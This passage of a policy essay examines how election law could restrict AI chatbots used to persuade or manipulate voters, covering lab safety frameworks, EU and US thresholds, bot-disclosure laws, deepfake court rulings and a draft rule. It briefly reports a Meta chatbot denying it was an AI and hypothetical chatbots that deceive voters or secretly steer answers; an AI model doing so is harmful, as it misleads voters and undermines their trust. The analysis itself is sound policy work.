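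The framework does not quantify "substantially" or "severe". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That criticism is fair for the framework as a whole, and especially for manipulation, where the level is so loosely worded. Severe harm is also a much higher bar than a ban on election manipulation would set. For example, a chatbot that deceived every voter in one city's rail referendum would probably not meet it.

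OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, on a scale from low to critical. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would no longer assess models for this risk before release. It would instead rely on its terms of service, including limits on political campaigning, and on monitoring how people use the models.

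In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research category, the label for possible severe risks that the company does not yet formally track. thezvi also regretted that other companies' frameworks left persuasion out. Google DeepMind added its level for manipulation five months later.

OpenAI's reliance on monitoring has some merit, because a ban on manipulation concerns what people do with a model, and monitoring can reveal that while a test before release cannot. But OpenAI holds the monitoring records. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says OpenAI's models are designed not to nudge users by concealing relevant facts, the tactic the rail chatbot uses, but it gives no test scores for manipulation, so outsiders have to trust that the models behave as designed.

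The EU's voluntary code of practice is stricter on paper. A company that signs it agrees to assess harmful manipulation as one of four named risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The code's definition covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A signatory must assess this risk even if its own framework leaves persuasion out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from the one that no longer covers persuasion, sets out a process for identifying such dangers, which the code calls "systemic risks".

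Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. They must report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. After release, they must generally give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. That access would let an outsider run a test like Anthropic's third.

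But the code lets each company set its own levels, and the companies are still working out what to test for. The agenda for the third meeting of the European Commission's taskforce of signatories included how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The code's safety rules also apply only to the most capable general-purpose models, so they probably wouldn't cover a small model trained to persuade.

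## Borrowing limits of size, money and time from election law

Election law has long had to separate campaigning from other speech without being able to measure influence. In the 1990s, American legislators worried about advertisements that attacked a candidate while claiming to discuss an issue. Nobody could show how many votes these advertisements changed, so Congress based its rule on facts that anyone could count, such as the number of days left before the vote and the number of people a television station reaches. Each of these is a trigger, an observable quantity that makes a rule apply when it crosses a set threshold.

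An AI ban could work the same way, but most of the existing numerical limits suit television, where an advertiser buys a slot and every viewer sees the same thirty seconds. A chatbot's operator doesn't buy airtime, and the chatbot can say something different in every conversation.

### A list of magic words

The first American test for which election messages to regulate depended on their wording. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court narrowed parts of campaign finance law to cover only express advocacy, meaning messages that openly call for a candidate's election or defeat. A footnote gave examples such as "vote for", "elect" and "defeat", which lawyers came to call the magic words.

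Anyone with a transcript can apply such a test, but campaigns can avoid it just as easily. The U.S. Supreme Court's 2003 ruling in *McConnell v. Federal Election Comm'n* describes how parties and candidates ran "issue ads" to affect elections but left out phrases like "Vote Against Jane Doe".

The Brennan Center, a legal institute that favoured stricter rules, found that candidates themselves rarely used the words. They appeared in only 4% of congressional candidates' advertisements in 1998 and 9% of congressional and presidential candidates' advertisements in 2000. These candidates were free to say "vote for me" and obviously wanted votes. Looking for the words is therefore a bad test for election advertising, because it misses more than 90% of candidates' own advertisements.

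A test based on forbidden phrases would work even less well on chatbots. An operator could instruct the model never to use those phrases, and it would remain almost as persuasive, because in most of the experiments chatbots persuaded people by supplying facts.

### Dates, reach and a reporting line

In 2002 Congress added a category called electioneering communications. The current regulation, *Electioneering communication* in the eCFR (the government's online code of federal rules), covers broadcast, cable and satellite messages that refer to a clearly identified candidate for federal office and go out within 60 days before a general election or 30 days before a primary. For a House or Senate race, at least 50,000 people in the district or state must be able to receive the message.

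An official applying these conditions doesn't have to assess anyone's intent or whether the advertisement is true. A photograph of the candidate or a phrase like "your Congressman" is enough.

Anyone who spends more than $10,000 on such advertisements in a calendar year must notify the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within 24 hours, according to the FEC's *Electioneering communications*. The Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Law* adds that the sponsor must file again each time it spends another $10,000.

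As well as requiring reporting, the law at first barred companies and unions from paying for these advertisements out of their general funds. Wisconsin Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, wanted to run advertisements throughout August 2004 asking voters to contact the state's two senators about the blocking of judicial nominees. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Election Comm'n v. Wisconsin Right to Life, Inc* records that these advertisements, legal through 14 August, would have become illegal on 15 August, 30 days before the primary.

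In *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life, Inc.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the group by five votes to four, as Whitaker explains in a summary for Congress. Under the Court's test, the ban could apply to an advertisement only if nobody could reasonably read it as anything except a call to vote for or against a particular candidate. The Court wanted a test that required little or no evidence-gathering, avoided weighing many factors, and gave speakers the benefit of the doubt.

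Those are sensible aims for an AI ban too, but the test would exempt almost every persuasive chatbot, because a chatbot that answers a voter's questions about a candidate's tax plan can nearly always pass for a source of information.

The Court struck down the ban on corporate spending altogether in *Citizens United* (2010), and companies and unions may now run such advertisements, according to the FEC's *Making electioneering communications*. They must still report their spending and name themselves in the advertisement. On television, the written notice naming them must stay on screen for at least four seconds and fill at least 4% of the picture's height. A drafter could define a chatbot's notice just as exactly, so that an inspector could check it from a screenshot.

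### Counting the audience

The electioneering rule does not cover chatbots because it exempts the internet, email, telephone calls and print. It also applies only to messages about candidates for federal office, so it would not cover the rail referendum even if the construction firm bought television time.

Deleting the internet exemption would not fix this, because the figure of 50,000 measures how many people could receive a broadcast, whether or not they do. For an FM radio station, officials take the population of the part of the district inside its service area. For a cable system, they multiply the number of subscribers by the average size of an American household. At 2.5 people per household, a system with 20,000 subscribers counts as reaching 50,000 people.

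This is crude, but it lets advertisers know before they act whether the rule applies to them. Under the regulation, the Federal Communications Commission publishes the reach of each station on its website. If the website shows a reach of fewer than 50,000 people by the day the advertisement runs, the advertiser has a complete defence. If the website gives no figure, the advertiser can rely on a letter from the station. Building the database was hard work, as both agencies had expected (FEC, 2002). An AI ban should include the same kind of defence, because a campaign that can check in advance whether the ban applies has less reason to stay silent out of caution.

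Potential reach is a useless measure for chatbots, though. Anyone with an internet connection can reach the rail chatbot, so it would exceed the limit, as would every public website. If an official instead treated each conversation as a separate communication, none would exceed the limit, because each has an audience of one.

The law would therefore have to count the people a chatbot actually talked to. The operator can track that total and see when it is nearing the limit. But an operator could run ten chatbots under ten names and keep each one below the limit. To prevent this, the law would have to combine the totals for all chatbots that the same person pays for or controls. An official could do so only after finding out who that person is, which the operator may be hiding.

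### Counting the money

Money is easier to add up, and American election law sets several thresholds in dollars. A group becomes a political committee, and must register and report, once it raises or spends more than $1,000 in a year to influence federal elections (eCFR). Outside groups that expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat must report within 48 hours once their spending on a race reaches $10,000. In the last 20 days before the vote, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours (eCFR). These rules on express advocacy cover more than broadcasting, so they could apply to a chatbot that tells people whom to vote for.

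The law adds up a group's spending, so a group cannot avoid the $10,000 threshold by buying twenty small advertisements instead of a large one. But twenty allied groups that each spend $9,000 can still avoid it, unless a regulator shows that they are really one group.

Spending is a poor measure of how many conversations a chatbot holds. In the 2025 cost estimates by Chen and colleagues, advertisements to recruit participants made up nearly all the cost, and running the model cost only about five cents per conversation. At that price, someone who already had an audience, such as the owner of a popular website, could run roughly 200,000 conversations for $10,000 in running costs. Staff and software would cost extra, but about the same amount for a thousand conversations as for a hundred thousand.

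A spending limit also misses posts that look unpaid. Campaigns can pay influencers instead of platforms, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that no federal rule makes influencers disclose the payment. In 2023, California passed a law requiring disclosure, but its campaign watchdog has to ask a court to order an influencer to comply, which can take months.

The UK partly closes this gap by looking at who is speaking as well as whether anyone paid. Since November 2023, the Elections Act 2022 has required paid online political advertisements to carry an imprint, a line giving the name and address of the people responsible. Unpaid election material also needs an imprint if it comes from a party, a candidate, a registered campaigner or someone acting for them. A network of unpaid fake accounts with no link to any of these would not need one. The duty also applies only to material published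 to the public or a section of it, so it probably does not cover a private reply to one voter.

The EU's political advertising regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025, has a wider definition. It covers messages by or for political actors such as parties and candidates, unless they are purely private or commercial. It also covers messages from anyone else that are both designed and likely to influence a vote or a piece of legislation. Normally the message must involve payment, in-house work or an advertising campaign, so citizens who post their own opinions are not covered. The rail chatbot probably is, since the construction firm is paying for messages designed to win a referendum.

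This regulation requires political advertisements to carry a label that identifies them as political, names the sponsor and the vote concerned, and discloses any targeting. It forbids online targeting based on profiles of people's religion, political opinions or other sensitive traits, even with their consent. In the three months before a vote, firms may not sell political advertising services to most sponsors from outside the EU. This should stop a foreign company from openly buying advertisements, but it does not stop a foreign bot farm from running its own accounts without buying advertising services.

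Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, both citing legal uncertainty. Drafters of an AI ban should take this seriously because campaigns that can no longer buy advertisements have more reason to turn to unpaid posts and chatbots. These are harder for outsiders to trace than paid advertisements, which leave invoices and often appear in platforms' public ad libraries.

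### Counting the days

Legislators have chosen quite different periods. In *The Right to Lie with AI*, Stewart and Littau count at least 20 US states with laws on political deepfakes, and Texas was among the first to pass one.

| Law | Period before the vote | What applies during it |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on electioneering communications | 60 days, or 30 before a primary | Sponsors of broadcast advertisements that mention a candidate must report and name themselves |
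| Texas deepfake law | 30 days | Distributing a deepfake video to influence the election is a crime |
| South Korea's Public Official Election Act, as amended from January 2024 | 90 days | Campaigning with realistic AI-made video, images or sound is illegal; at other times it needs a label |
| EU political advertising regulation | Three months | Most sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising services |
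| UK imprint rules | None | The duty applies all year |

A campaign could evade a time limit by acting before it begins, but its persuasion would be less effective because opinions drift back in the months after a conversation. If it held its conversations 91 days before an election to avoid a 90-day ban, most of their effect would be gone by the vote.

Covert networks lose much less by starting early. An operator can spend a year giving fake accounts a history and a following before any regulated period begins, then use them in the final week. A ban on messages that applied only during that period would still cover the final week, but a ban on creating fake accounts with the same time limit would miss most of the preparation.

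When a law applies for a fixed period before election day, early voters get less protection. Texans could vote from 19 October 2026 in the 3 November election, so the state's 30-day deepfake law protected the first voters for only about 15 days before they could cast a ballot. Counting back from the first day of voting would give them the full 30 days.

An unscheduled election can be called too late for a 90-day window to apply in full. South Korea elected a president in June 2025, 60 days after its Constitutional Court removed the previous one, so nobody knew 90 days before the vote that there would be an election. The country's labelling duty helps because it applies all year. A drafter could likewise require disclosure from chatbots at all times and keep the stricter rules for the weeks before a vote.

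South Korea's ban would still miss most chatbots, because it covers video, images and sound. The rail chatbot only writes text.

### Bot laws without a minimum size

California has had a law aimed at bots in elections since 2019. A person who runs a deceptive bot can break it by deceiving one Californian, even on a tiny website. People sometimes describe the law as applying only to platforms with at least ten million monthly American users, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) uses that figure only to define "online platform", and uses that term only to exempt companies that provide services to such platforms. The law firm Perkins Coie also reads the figure as part of the exemption.

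The law is also narrow because it covers only people who intend to mislead others about a bot's artificial identity. They must do so to knowingly deceive people about the content of the communication, with the aim of influencing a vote or selling something. A bot that poses as a neighbour and tells only the truth may therefore be legal. The rail chatbot is also allowed, because anyone who discloses that a bot is a bot escapes liability, even if they don't name the sponsor.

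A campaign could also avoid the law if its account falls outside the definition of a bot, which is an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the activity is not the work of a person. A firm whose staff send the first text by hand, as campaign texting firms usually do, could argue that enough of the exchange was human. The law may not cover ordinary text messages at all, since it applies only to public-facing websites and applications.

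California legislators tried to simplify this in 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) describes a bill that would have required a bot to disclose in its first message that it was a bot and to answer truthfully when asked about it. Prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation without proving any intention to influence a vote.

The duty to answer truthfully matters because an inspector who checks only for an on-screen notice could pass a chatbot that misleads people when they ask whether it is an AI. The committee cites WIRED's tests of a Meta chatbot that played the chef Roy Choi. When reporters asked whether it was an AI, the chatbot replied that it was "the real deal, baby!", even though a notice on the screen said that AI generated the messages.

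The bill passed the Assembly 77 to 2 and had Microsoft's support. A committee then held it back in August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025). Both the 2018 law and this bill suit conversations better than any advertising rule does, because an official needs only a transcript to check whether the bot disclosed itself. Neither addresses a chatbot that discloses that it is an AI but not who is paying for it.

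In February 2024, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court wrote rules for campaign chatbots, again with no minimum audience. A campaign that uses a chatbot to talk to voters must label it as AI, and the chatbot may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. The second rule covers only real people, so only the labelling duty would apply to a chatbot posing as an invented neighbour.

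### The EU's test of purpose

The EU's AI Act defines its election category by a system's purpose and sets no numerical threshold. Annex III, point 8(b), classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output voters never see directly, such as tools for organising a campaign. Recital 62 justifies the category by the risk of "undue external interference with the right to vote" and of harm to democracy.

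High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must assess and reduce the risks, document how the system works, and build in automatic logging and human oversight. The logs would help an investigator, although the Act does not clearly require them to include full transcripts.

The European Commission published draft guidance on the category on 19 May 2026 (Agence Europe, *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (European Commission, 2026) treat the actual result as "immaterial", so an official does not have to show that anyone's vote changed. Influencing voting includes persuading people to stay at home. The draft covers local referendums and applies whether a party, an advocacy group or anyone else uses the system.

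The European Commission gives three examples of systems in the category: a chatbot that political actors use to win support for a candidate or policy, software that targets political advertisements, and a tool that matches voters with parties. It excludes a neutral chatbot that gives voting times and places on behalf of an election authority, and software that drafts slogans for a party to review and deliver itself.

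The exclusion for drafting makes sense for an AI tool that helps a speechwriter, but it could also cover a campaign that has AI write 25,000 personal replies and pays someone to press "send" on each. It would be hard to establish afterwards whether that person really reviewed them. The final guidelines should specify how much human review is enough to exclude a system from the category.

The rail chatbot belongs in the category if the construction firm built it to win the referendum. But the draft relies on the purpose "as specified by the provider", and the firm could describe its chatbot as a guide to the project. Advertising the chatbot to clients as a way to win votes would reveal the firm's real purpose. The chatbot's hidden instructions might also reveal it, if an official could get them.

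General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT are the biggest uncertainty. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy welcomes the draft as broader than it had expected, but finds the treatment of these assistants "somewhat buried". The draft excludes assistants with sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice or offering only neutral facts about elections. The group infers that an assistant without such safeguards could count as a voter advice tool, and asks the Commission to say so openly.

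If that reading is correct, a provider could fall into the high-risk category because its assistant answered a question about which party to choose, even though nobody built it to influence votes. That would be hard to reconcile with another passage in the draft, which requires a system to be directed at influencing elections, not just capable of it. A provider that secretly steers its assistant towards a party should be in the category on either reading, but only if someone can prove the steering.

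The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, so the rules will not apply to election systems until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). France is due to elect a president in the spring of 2027, more than seven months before the rules take effect.

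## Keeping the ban within free speech law

A ban can be easy to enforce and still violate free speech law. If a legislature forbade chatbots from naming any candidate in the 60 days before an election, an official could identify violations from dated transcripts alone, but an American court would almost certainly strike the law down. Judges have already blocked laws against election deepfakes in California, Hawaii and Montana, none of them because violations were hard to prove.

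### What an American court asks

The First Amendment limits how governments may regulate speech but does not apply to private companies, so OpenAI is free to ban campaigning from its products.

A judge first asks whether a law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of the speech's subject or message. A rule against false statements about candidates is content-based, as is almost any ban on political manipulation, but a rule against loudspeakers after 10 p.m. is not.

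A content-based law normally has to pass strict scrutiny, and few do. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same goal. A law is even less likely to survive if it favours one viewpoint, for example by forbidding fakes that make a candidate look bad but allowing fakes that make her look good. Judges can also strike down a law for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

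Proving a compelling interest is easier than proving that milder measures would fail. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge John Mendez accepted that deepfakes put elections at risk and that California had a compelling interest in addressing that risk. The state lost because it hadn't shown that fact-checking, public education and other milder measures wouldn't work.

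More evidence that chatbots change minds would therefore add little to a government's case for the ban, and showing that warnings work could weaken it. In Orchinik and Rand's experiment, a short notice cut persuasion by about half, so a judge who read the study would ask why the state had not simply required the notice.

### Lies, leaflets and sponsors

Under US law, a statement does not lose free speech protection just because it is a lie. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed on this in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), though they split over the reasoning. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had told a public meeting in 2007 that he held the Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military, and a federal law made his claim a crime. The Court struck down that law. Governments can still punish lies that do specific harm, as in fraud, perjury and defamation.

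Opponents of an AI ban could sue before anyone enforces it. There is a precedent in the challenge to an Ohio law that punished false statements about candidates. The Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, wanted a billboard accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. It based the accusation on his vote for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the state's elections commission, and the billboard's owner refused to put up the message. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court decided only that the group could challenge the law without waiting for a prosecution. A federal appeals court struck the law down two years later.

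*281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014) is closer to the rail referendum. Minnesota had made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly spread false claims about a ballot question. Groups that campaigned against school taxes sued. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, struck the law down, partly because opponents could answer false claims publicly (counterspeech). The judges also worried that campaigns would file complaints just to tie up their rivals before a vote.

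Courts are more likely to uphold a ban on lies about how to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on political clothing at polling places, but wrote in a footnote that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The footnote is not binding, because the Court didn't need it to decide the case, but it is a strong hint. Mendez also suggested that California could limit its law to demonstrable falsehoods about matters such as the time and place of voting.

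Some precedents on concealment support a ban and others weigh against it. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving off her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not punish her and called anonymous pamphleteering an honourable tradition.

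In *Citizens United*, however, eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules for electioneering advertisements. They applied exacting scrutiny, a less demanding test that asks whether the disclosure is substantially related to an important public purpose. They found that telling voters who was speaking to them was such a purpose. In 2021 the Court made this test harder to pass by requiring that disclosure rules also be narrowly tailored.

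McIntyre acted alone and spent her own modest funds, which is a good reason for a concealment test to apply only above a set level of spending or audience size. That threshold would exempt people like her and also save officials work. A construction firm that pays for a chatbot to help it win a referendum is much more like the sponsors in *Citizens United*.

### What happened to the state deepfake laws

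In *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, Gardner and Cleland (2026) report that 31 states have election deepfake laws. Some ban the deepfakes and others require a label. Judges have examined only a few of these laws.

| Law | What it covers | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Deceptive digital media likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in a result | Judge barred enforcement against the plaintiffs, August 2025 |
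| California AB 2655 | Large platforms' duty to remove election deepfakes | Struck down, August 2025 |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Deceptive media that risk harming a candidate or changing how people vote | Struck down, January 2026 |
| Montana's 2025 law | Unlabelled AI media meant to injure a candidate or party, or to deceive voters | Judge barred enforcement against the plaintiffs for now, September 2026 |
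| Minnesota's 2023 law | Realistic deepfakes meant to injure a candidate or influence a result | Appeals court refused to block it, February 2026, without deciding whether it is constitutional |
| Texas's 2019 law | Deepfake videos meant to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence a result | Still on the books |

The California dispute began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a video in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called her the "ultimate diversity hire". California passed AB 2839 soon afterwards. Mendez found that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it punished only unflattering fakes. He also found the phrase "reasonably likely to harm" a candidate's prospects too vague. For example, a fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders might lose her some voters and win her others. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not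 say whether the law covered the Harris video.

AB 2839 allowed parody only if it carried a label, in type so large that the label would often have filled the screen. Mendez thought this "would kill the joke". The law also let anyone who received a fake sue over it, even if it hadn't harmed them. Gardner and Cleland write that the court permanently struck down the law, but the order protects only the named plaintiffs from enforcement. Anyone else the state pursued would have to make the same arguments in court, and would probably win.

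Mendez rejected AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, not because of the First Amendment. Section 230 is a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. AB 2655 gave large platforms 72 hours to remove an election deepfake after someone reported it, according to Pew Research Center (2025). Adams (2025), in *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos*, quotes Mendez's conclusion that "the whole statute is preempted". Section 230 is therefore a second obstacle for a state that wants platforms to police a ban, and only Congress can remove it.

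Hawaii's law came closest to an effect test. It covered people who recklessly spread deceptive media despite the risk of "changing the voting behavior of voters" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). Judge Shanlyn Park held that the law discriminated by content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026). Campaigners speak to change how people vote, so the wording about voting behavior did not distinguish a harmful fake from any other political message.

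Montana's legislators were more careful. Their law exempts satire, allows AI content that carries a disclaimer, and otherwise forbids it only in the last 60 days before an election (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). A group run by Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, had posted leaflets with doctored pictures of politicians holding pride flags. One of those politicians, the Republican Jennifer Carlson, complained to the state's commissioner of political practices. The commissioner dismissed the complaints on 20 August 2026 because he considered the leaflets outlandish enough to be satire (Ibrahim, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*, 2026).

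Judge Susan Watters blocked enforcement against Bartel's group anyway. Lutey (2026) explains in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that Watters thought the earlier complaints gave the group good reason to fear new ones in the general election. The law's main weakness was again that it singled out content made "with the intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party. Watters blocked enforcement despite the law's satire exemption, so drafters shouldn't expect such an exemption to make up for a viewpoint problem in the main prohibition.

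Minnesota's law has survived so far because its challengers keep failing on procedure. Kohls sued there too, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator. Elon Musk had shared the Harris video without its parody label, and Franson had shared Musk's post. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the Eighth Circuit (Colloton, 2026) held that Kohls had no case, because nobody could reasonably think a video labelled as parody was real. Franson's unlabelled copy was arguably illegal, since a sitting governor and a sitting US senator had thought the video realistic. But the court refused her an injunction because she had waited more than 16 months to ask for one and had voted for the law herself.

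The same video can therefore be lawful when its maker posts it and arguably criminal when someone else shares it. The plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected in their request for a rehearing that the word "parody" appeared only in the video's title. A label outside a file gets lost when people copy the file. A chatbot's operator can avoid this problem by putting the notice in the conversation.

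Musk's company X has also challenged the Minnesota law. The judge dismissed X's claim that Section 230 overrides the law, but did not rule on free speech (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). In December 2025 she denied X an early ruling in its favor because X had not shown that the law could harm it (Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*).

The Texas law is better drafted in one respect, because it covers fakes meant to "influence the result" as well as those meant to injure a candidate, so a flattering fake can also break it. Minnesota's law has similar wording. But Gardner and Cleland concede that the Texas law has never faced a challenge like the one to California's law, and that a Texas appeals court struck down a broader provision beside it.

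### The bills in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff reintroduced the AI Ads Act on 30 July 2026. It would forbid people from using AI to falsely represent a candidate or political committee, or to solicit campaign funds that way. WSJ Free Expression's *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine* reports that the bill would cover anyone who claims to act for a campaign. Existing law covers only candidates and their agents, and only misrepresentations that damage an opponent. Alex Sharpe of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, objects that dropping the word "damaging" would remove a limit that kept the law's scope close to fraud.

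Sharpe is right that the bill would be broader without the word, but keeping it would invite the objection that defeated the laws in California and Montana. A drafter could avoid both problems by requiring intent to deceive voters about who is speaking, whichever candidate benefits. The FAIR Elections Act, which targets lies meant to stop people voting, is safer than either version because it stays within what the *Mansky* footnote allows.

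### Whether the law should mention AI

Gardner and Cleland argue that legislators should punish specific deceptions, whatever technology is used. If a law defines AI narrowly, people can evade it by switching tools, and if it defines AI broadly, it may cover photo editing and autocomplete. A ban on telling voters the wrong polling date applies whether the message uses a cloned voice or a hired actor. They would limit such laws to deliberate deceptions that do concrete harm, such as impersonating an election official or hiding who paid for a message, and would focus on campaigns and paid consultants rather than everyone who shares a clip.

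The Federal Election Commission took this approach in 2024. The Regulatory Review reports that it declined to write binding rules on AI and instead explained that the existing prohibition on misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. But a technology-neutral rule keeps the gaps of the older rule it relies on, and this prohibition doesn't cover political action committees or private firms that run fake personas from abroad.

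Supporters of deepfake laws argue that AI changes the harm. The Montana Legislature justified its law by the unprecedented speed and scale at which deepfakes can spread misinformation. It also compared a deepfake to a video of someone speaking under threat, because a deepfake puts words in a real person's mouth. According to Stewart and Littau, a supporter of a similar bill in Georgia made this point by playing a committee AI-generated audio of two opponents praising the bill, but the bill did not pass.

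The point about speed is the weaker part of this reply. California's expert made the same point about deepfakes, but Mendez was not persuaded. He noted that fact-checking tools such as Community Notes and Grok were already in use and could work at scale.

The privacy of chatbot conversations is a much better reason for special rules. American courts trust counterspeech to deal with political lies, and anyone could watch the Harris video and answer it. But opponents of the rail line can't answer conversations that only the chatbot's operator sees.

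This supports a rule about openness more than a ban on content. In *(Synthetic) Stump Speech*, Paget prefers transparency to prohibition for political advertisements and proposes a public repository recording their synthetic content. The equivalent for a campaign chatbot would be to publish its sponsor and instructions. Neutral wording also works badly against a machine posing as a person. A human volunteer can't commit that deception, so the law has to mention automation somehow.

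It is probably best to write the rules on lies and hidden sponsors without mentioning AI, and to add a short rule for automated conversations above a certain size.

### Whose speech a chatbot's words are

The ban might avoid free speech objections if a chatbot's output were not speech, and some judges have left that possibility open. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to show in its feeds as expression, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether this would still hold if a company left those choices to an AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech.

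A drafter should not rely on a chatbot's lack of free speech rights to protect the ban, because the people who speak through it and those who receive its messages do have such rights. A campaign that instructs a chatbot to defend its tax plan is speaking through it, much as it speaks through a printed leaflet. Voters also have a right to receive information, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1965 when it struck down limits on mail containing foreign communist propaganda.

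The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations working abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a ban on covert networks run from Moscow or Beijing would be easier to defend than one on domestic networks. American voters could still claim a right to hear the messages, but their claim would be weak if the network had lied about where the messages came from.

Covert steering raises the hardest free speech question, because a provider could claim the same editorial freedom for its assistant that newspapers have when they endorse candidates. A ban on politically slanted answers would probably fail for that reason. A ban on secretly slanting them has a better chance, especially if the provider has told customers that its assistant is neutral, because the slant would then be ordinary consumer deception. The editorial defence is also awkward, because the provider would have to claim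 as its own message a slant it had hidden from users. It would then have trouble claiming Section 230 protection for the same words.

### More room in Europe, with conditions

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but permits restrictions only if they have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and are "necessary in a democratic society", which in practice means proportionate. People must also be able to foresee what the law forbids. EU courts apply a similar right under the EU's charter.

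The European Court of Human Rights has let governments restrict political speech further than an American court would. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), it upheld a complete ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight. The majority gave weight to the power of broadcasting and to the other media still open to campaigners.

But governments have lost election speech cases at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Bowman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the court ruled against a law that in effect stopped an anti-abortion campaigner from spending more than £5 on leaflets about candidates' views. In *Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019), it found that Polish judges, who had to rule on election material within 24 hours, had too readily treated a candidate's criticisms as lies.

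In the case most useful to a drafter, a Hungarian satirical party let voters use its phone app to post anonymous photographs of their ballots before a 2016 referendum. The authorities fined the party under a principle that people must exercise their rights "in accordance with their purpose". In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights held that the party could not have foreseen how the authorities would apply such a vague rule. A company accused of using "purposefully manipulative" techniques under the EU's AI Act could make much the same complaint.

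### How the four tests would fare

A falsehood test is most likely to survive in US courts if it covers only deliberate lies about voting procedures. After *Alvarez* and *281 Care*, a general ban on false campaign statements has almost no chance there. Such a ban would have a better chance in Europe, as long as judges separated facts from opinions.

A concealment test could require large operators to name their sponsor, which would be close to the disclosure rules the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United*. Courts are less certain to uphold a requirement that bots identify themselves, because Judge Mendez held that labels forced on political speech outside campaign finance must pass strict scrutiny. A short notice on an automated conversation is much easier to defend than a full-screen warning on a joke, because it doesn't interfere with the message.

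Courts would probably strike down a technique test that listed appeals to fear or guilt, which are part of ordinary campaigning. They could uphold one that covered only threats and invented deadlines, but it would add little, since governments can already punish true threats.

An effect test would be the hardest to defend in both systems. Even a limit of three percentage points is open to the same vagueness challenge as "likely to harm" a candidate, because operators can't tell in advance whether they will exceed it. In the US, the test would probably also fail narrow tailoring, because it would punish honest arguments that worked.

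## Setting the thresholds and trying them on cases

A ban on concealment has a better chance in court than most of the alternatives, but it still has to state in numbers how large an operation must be before the ban applies. Without that threshold, it would cover both Margaret McIntyre, who left her name off some of her leaflets, and a firm that runs a thousand fake accounts, because both hide who is speaking.

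The rule that follows is an illustration. No legislature has proposed it, and its figures are starting points for argument.

### A draft rule with three gates

The draft rule has three conditions, or gates, and an operator breaks it only by meeting all of them.

- Scale: within 90 days, the operator's automated system talks with 10,000 voters who each send at least two messages, or with 2% of the electorate if that is fewer. Running 50 accounts that pose as separate people also meets this gate, as does spending $100,000.
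- Purpose: the operation aims to influence how people vote, whether they vote, or what happens to a bill before a legislature.
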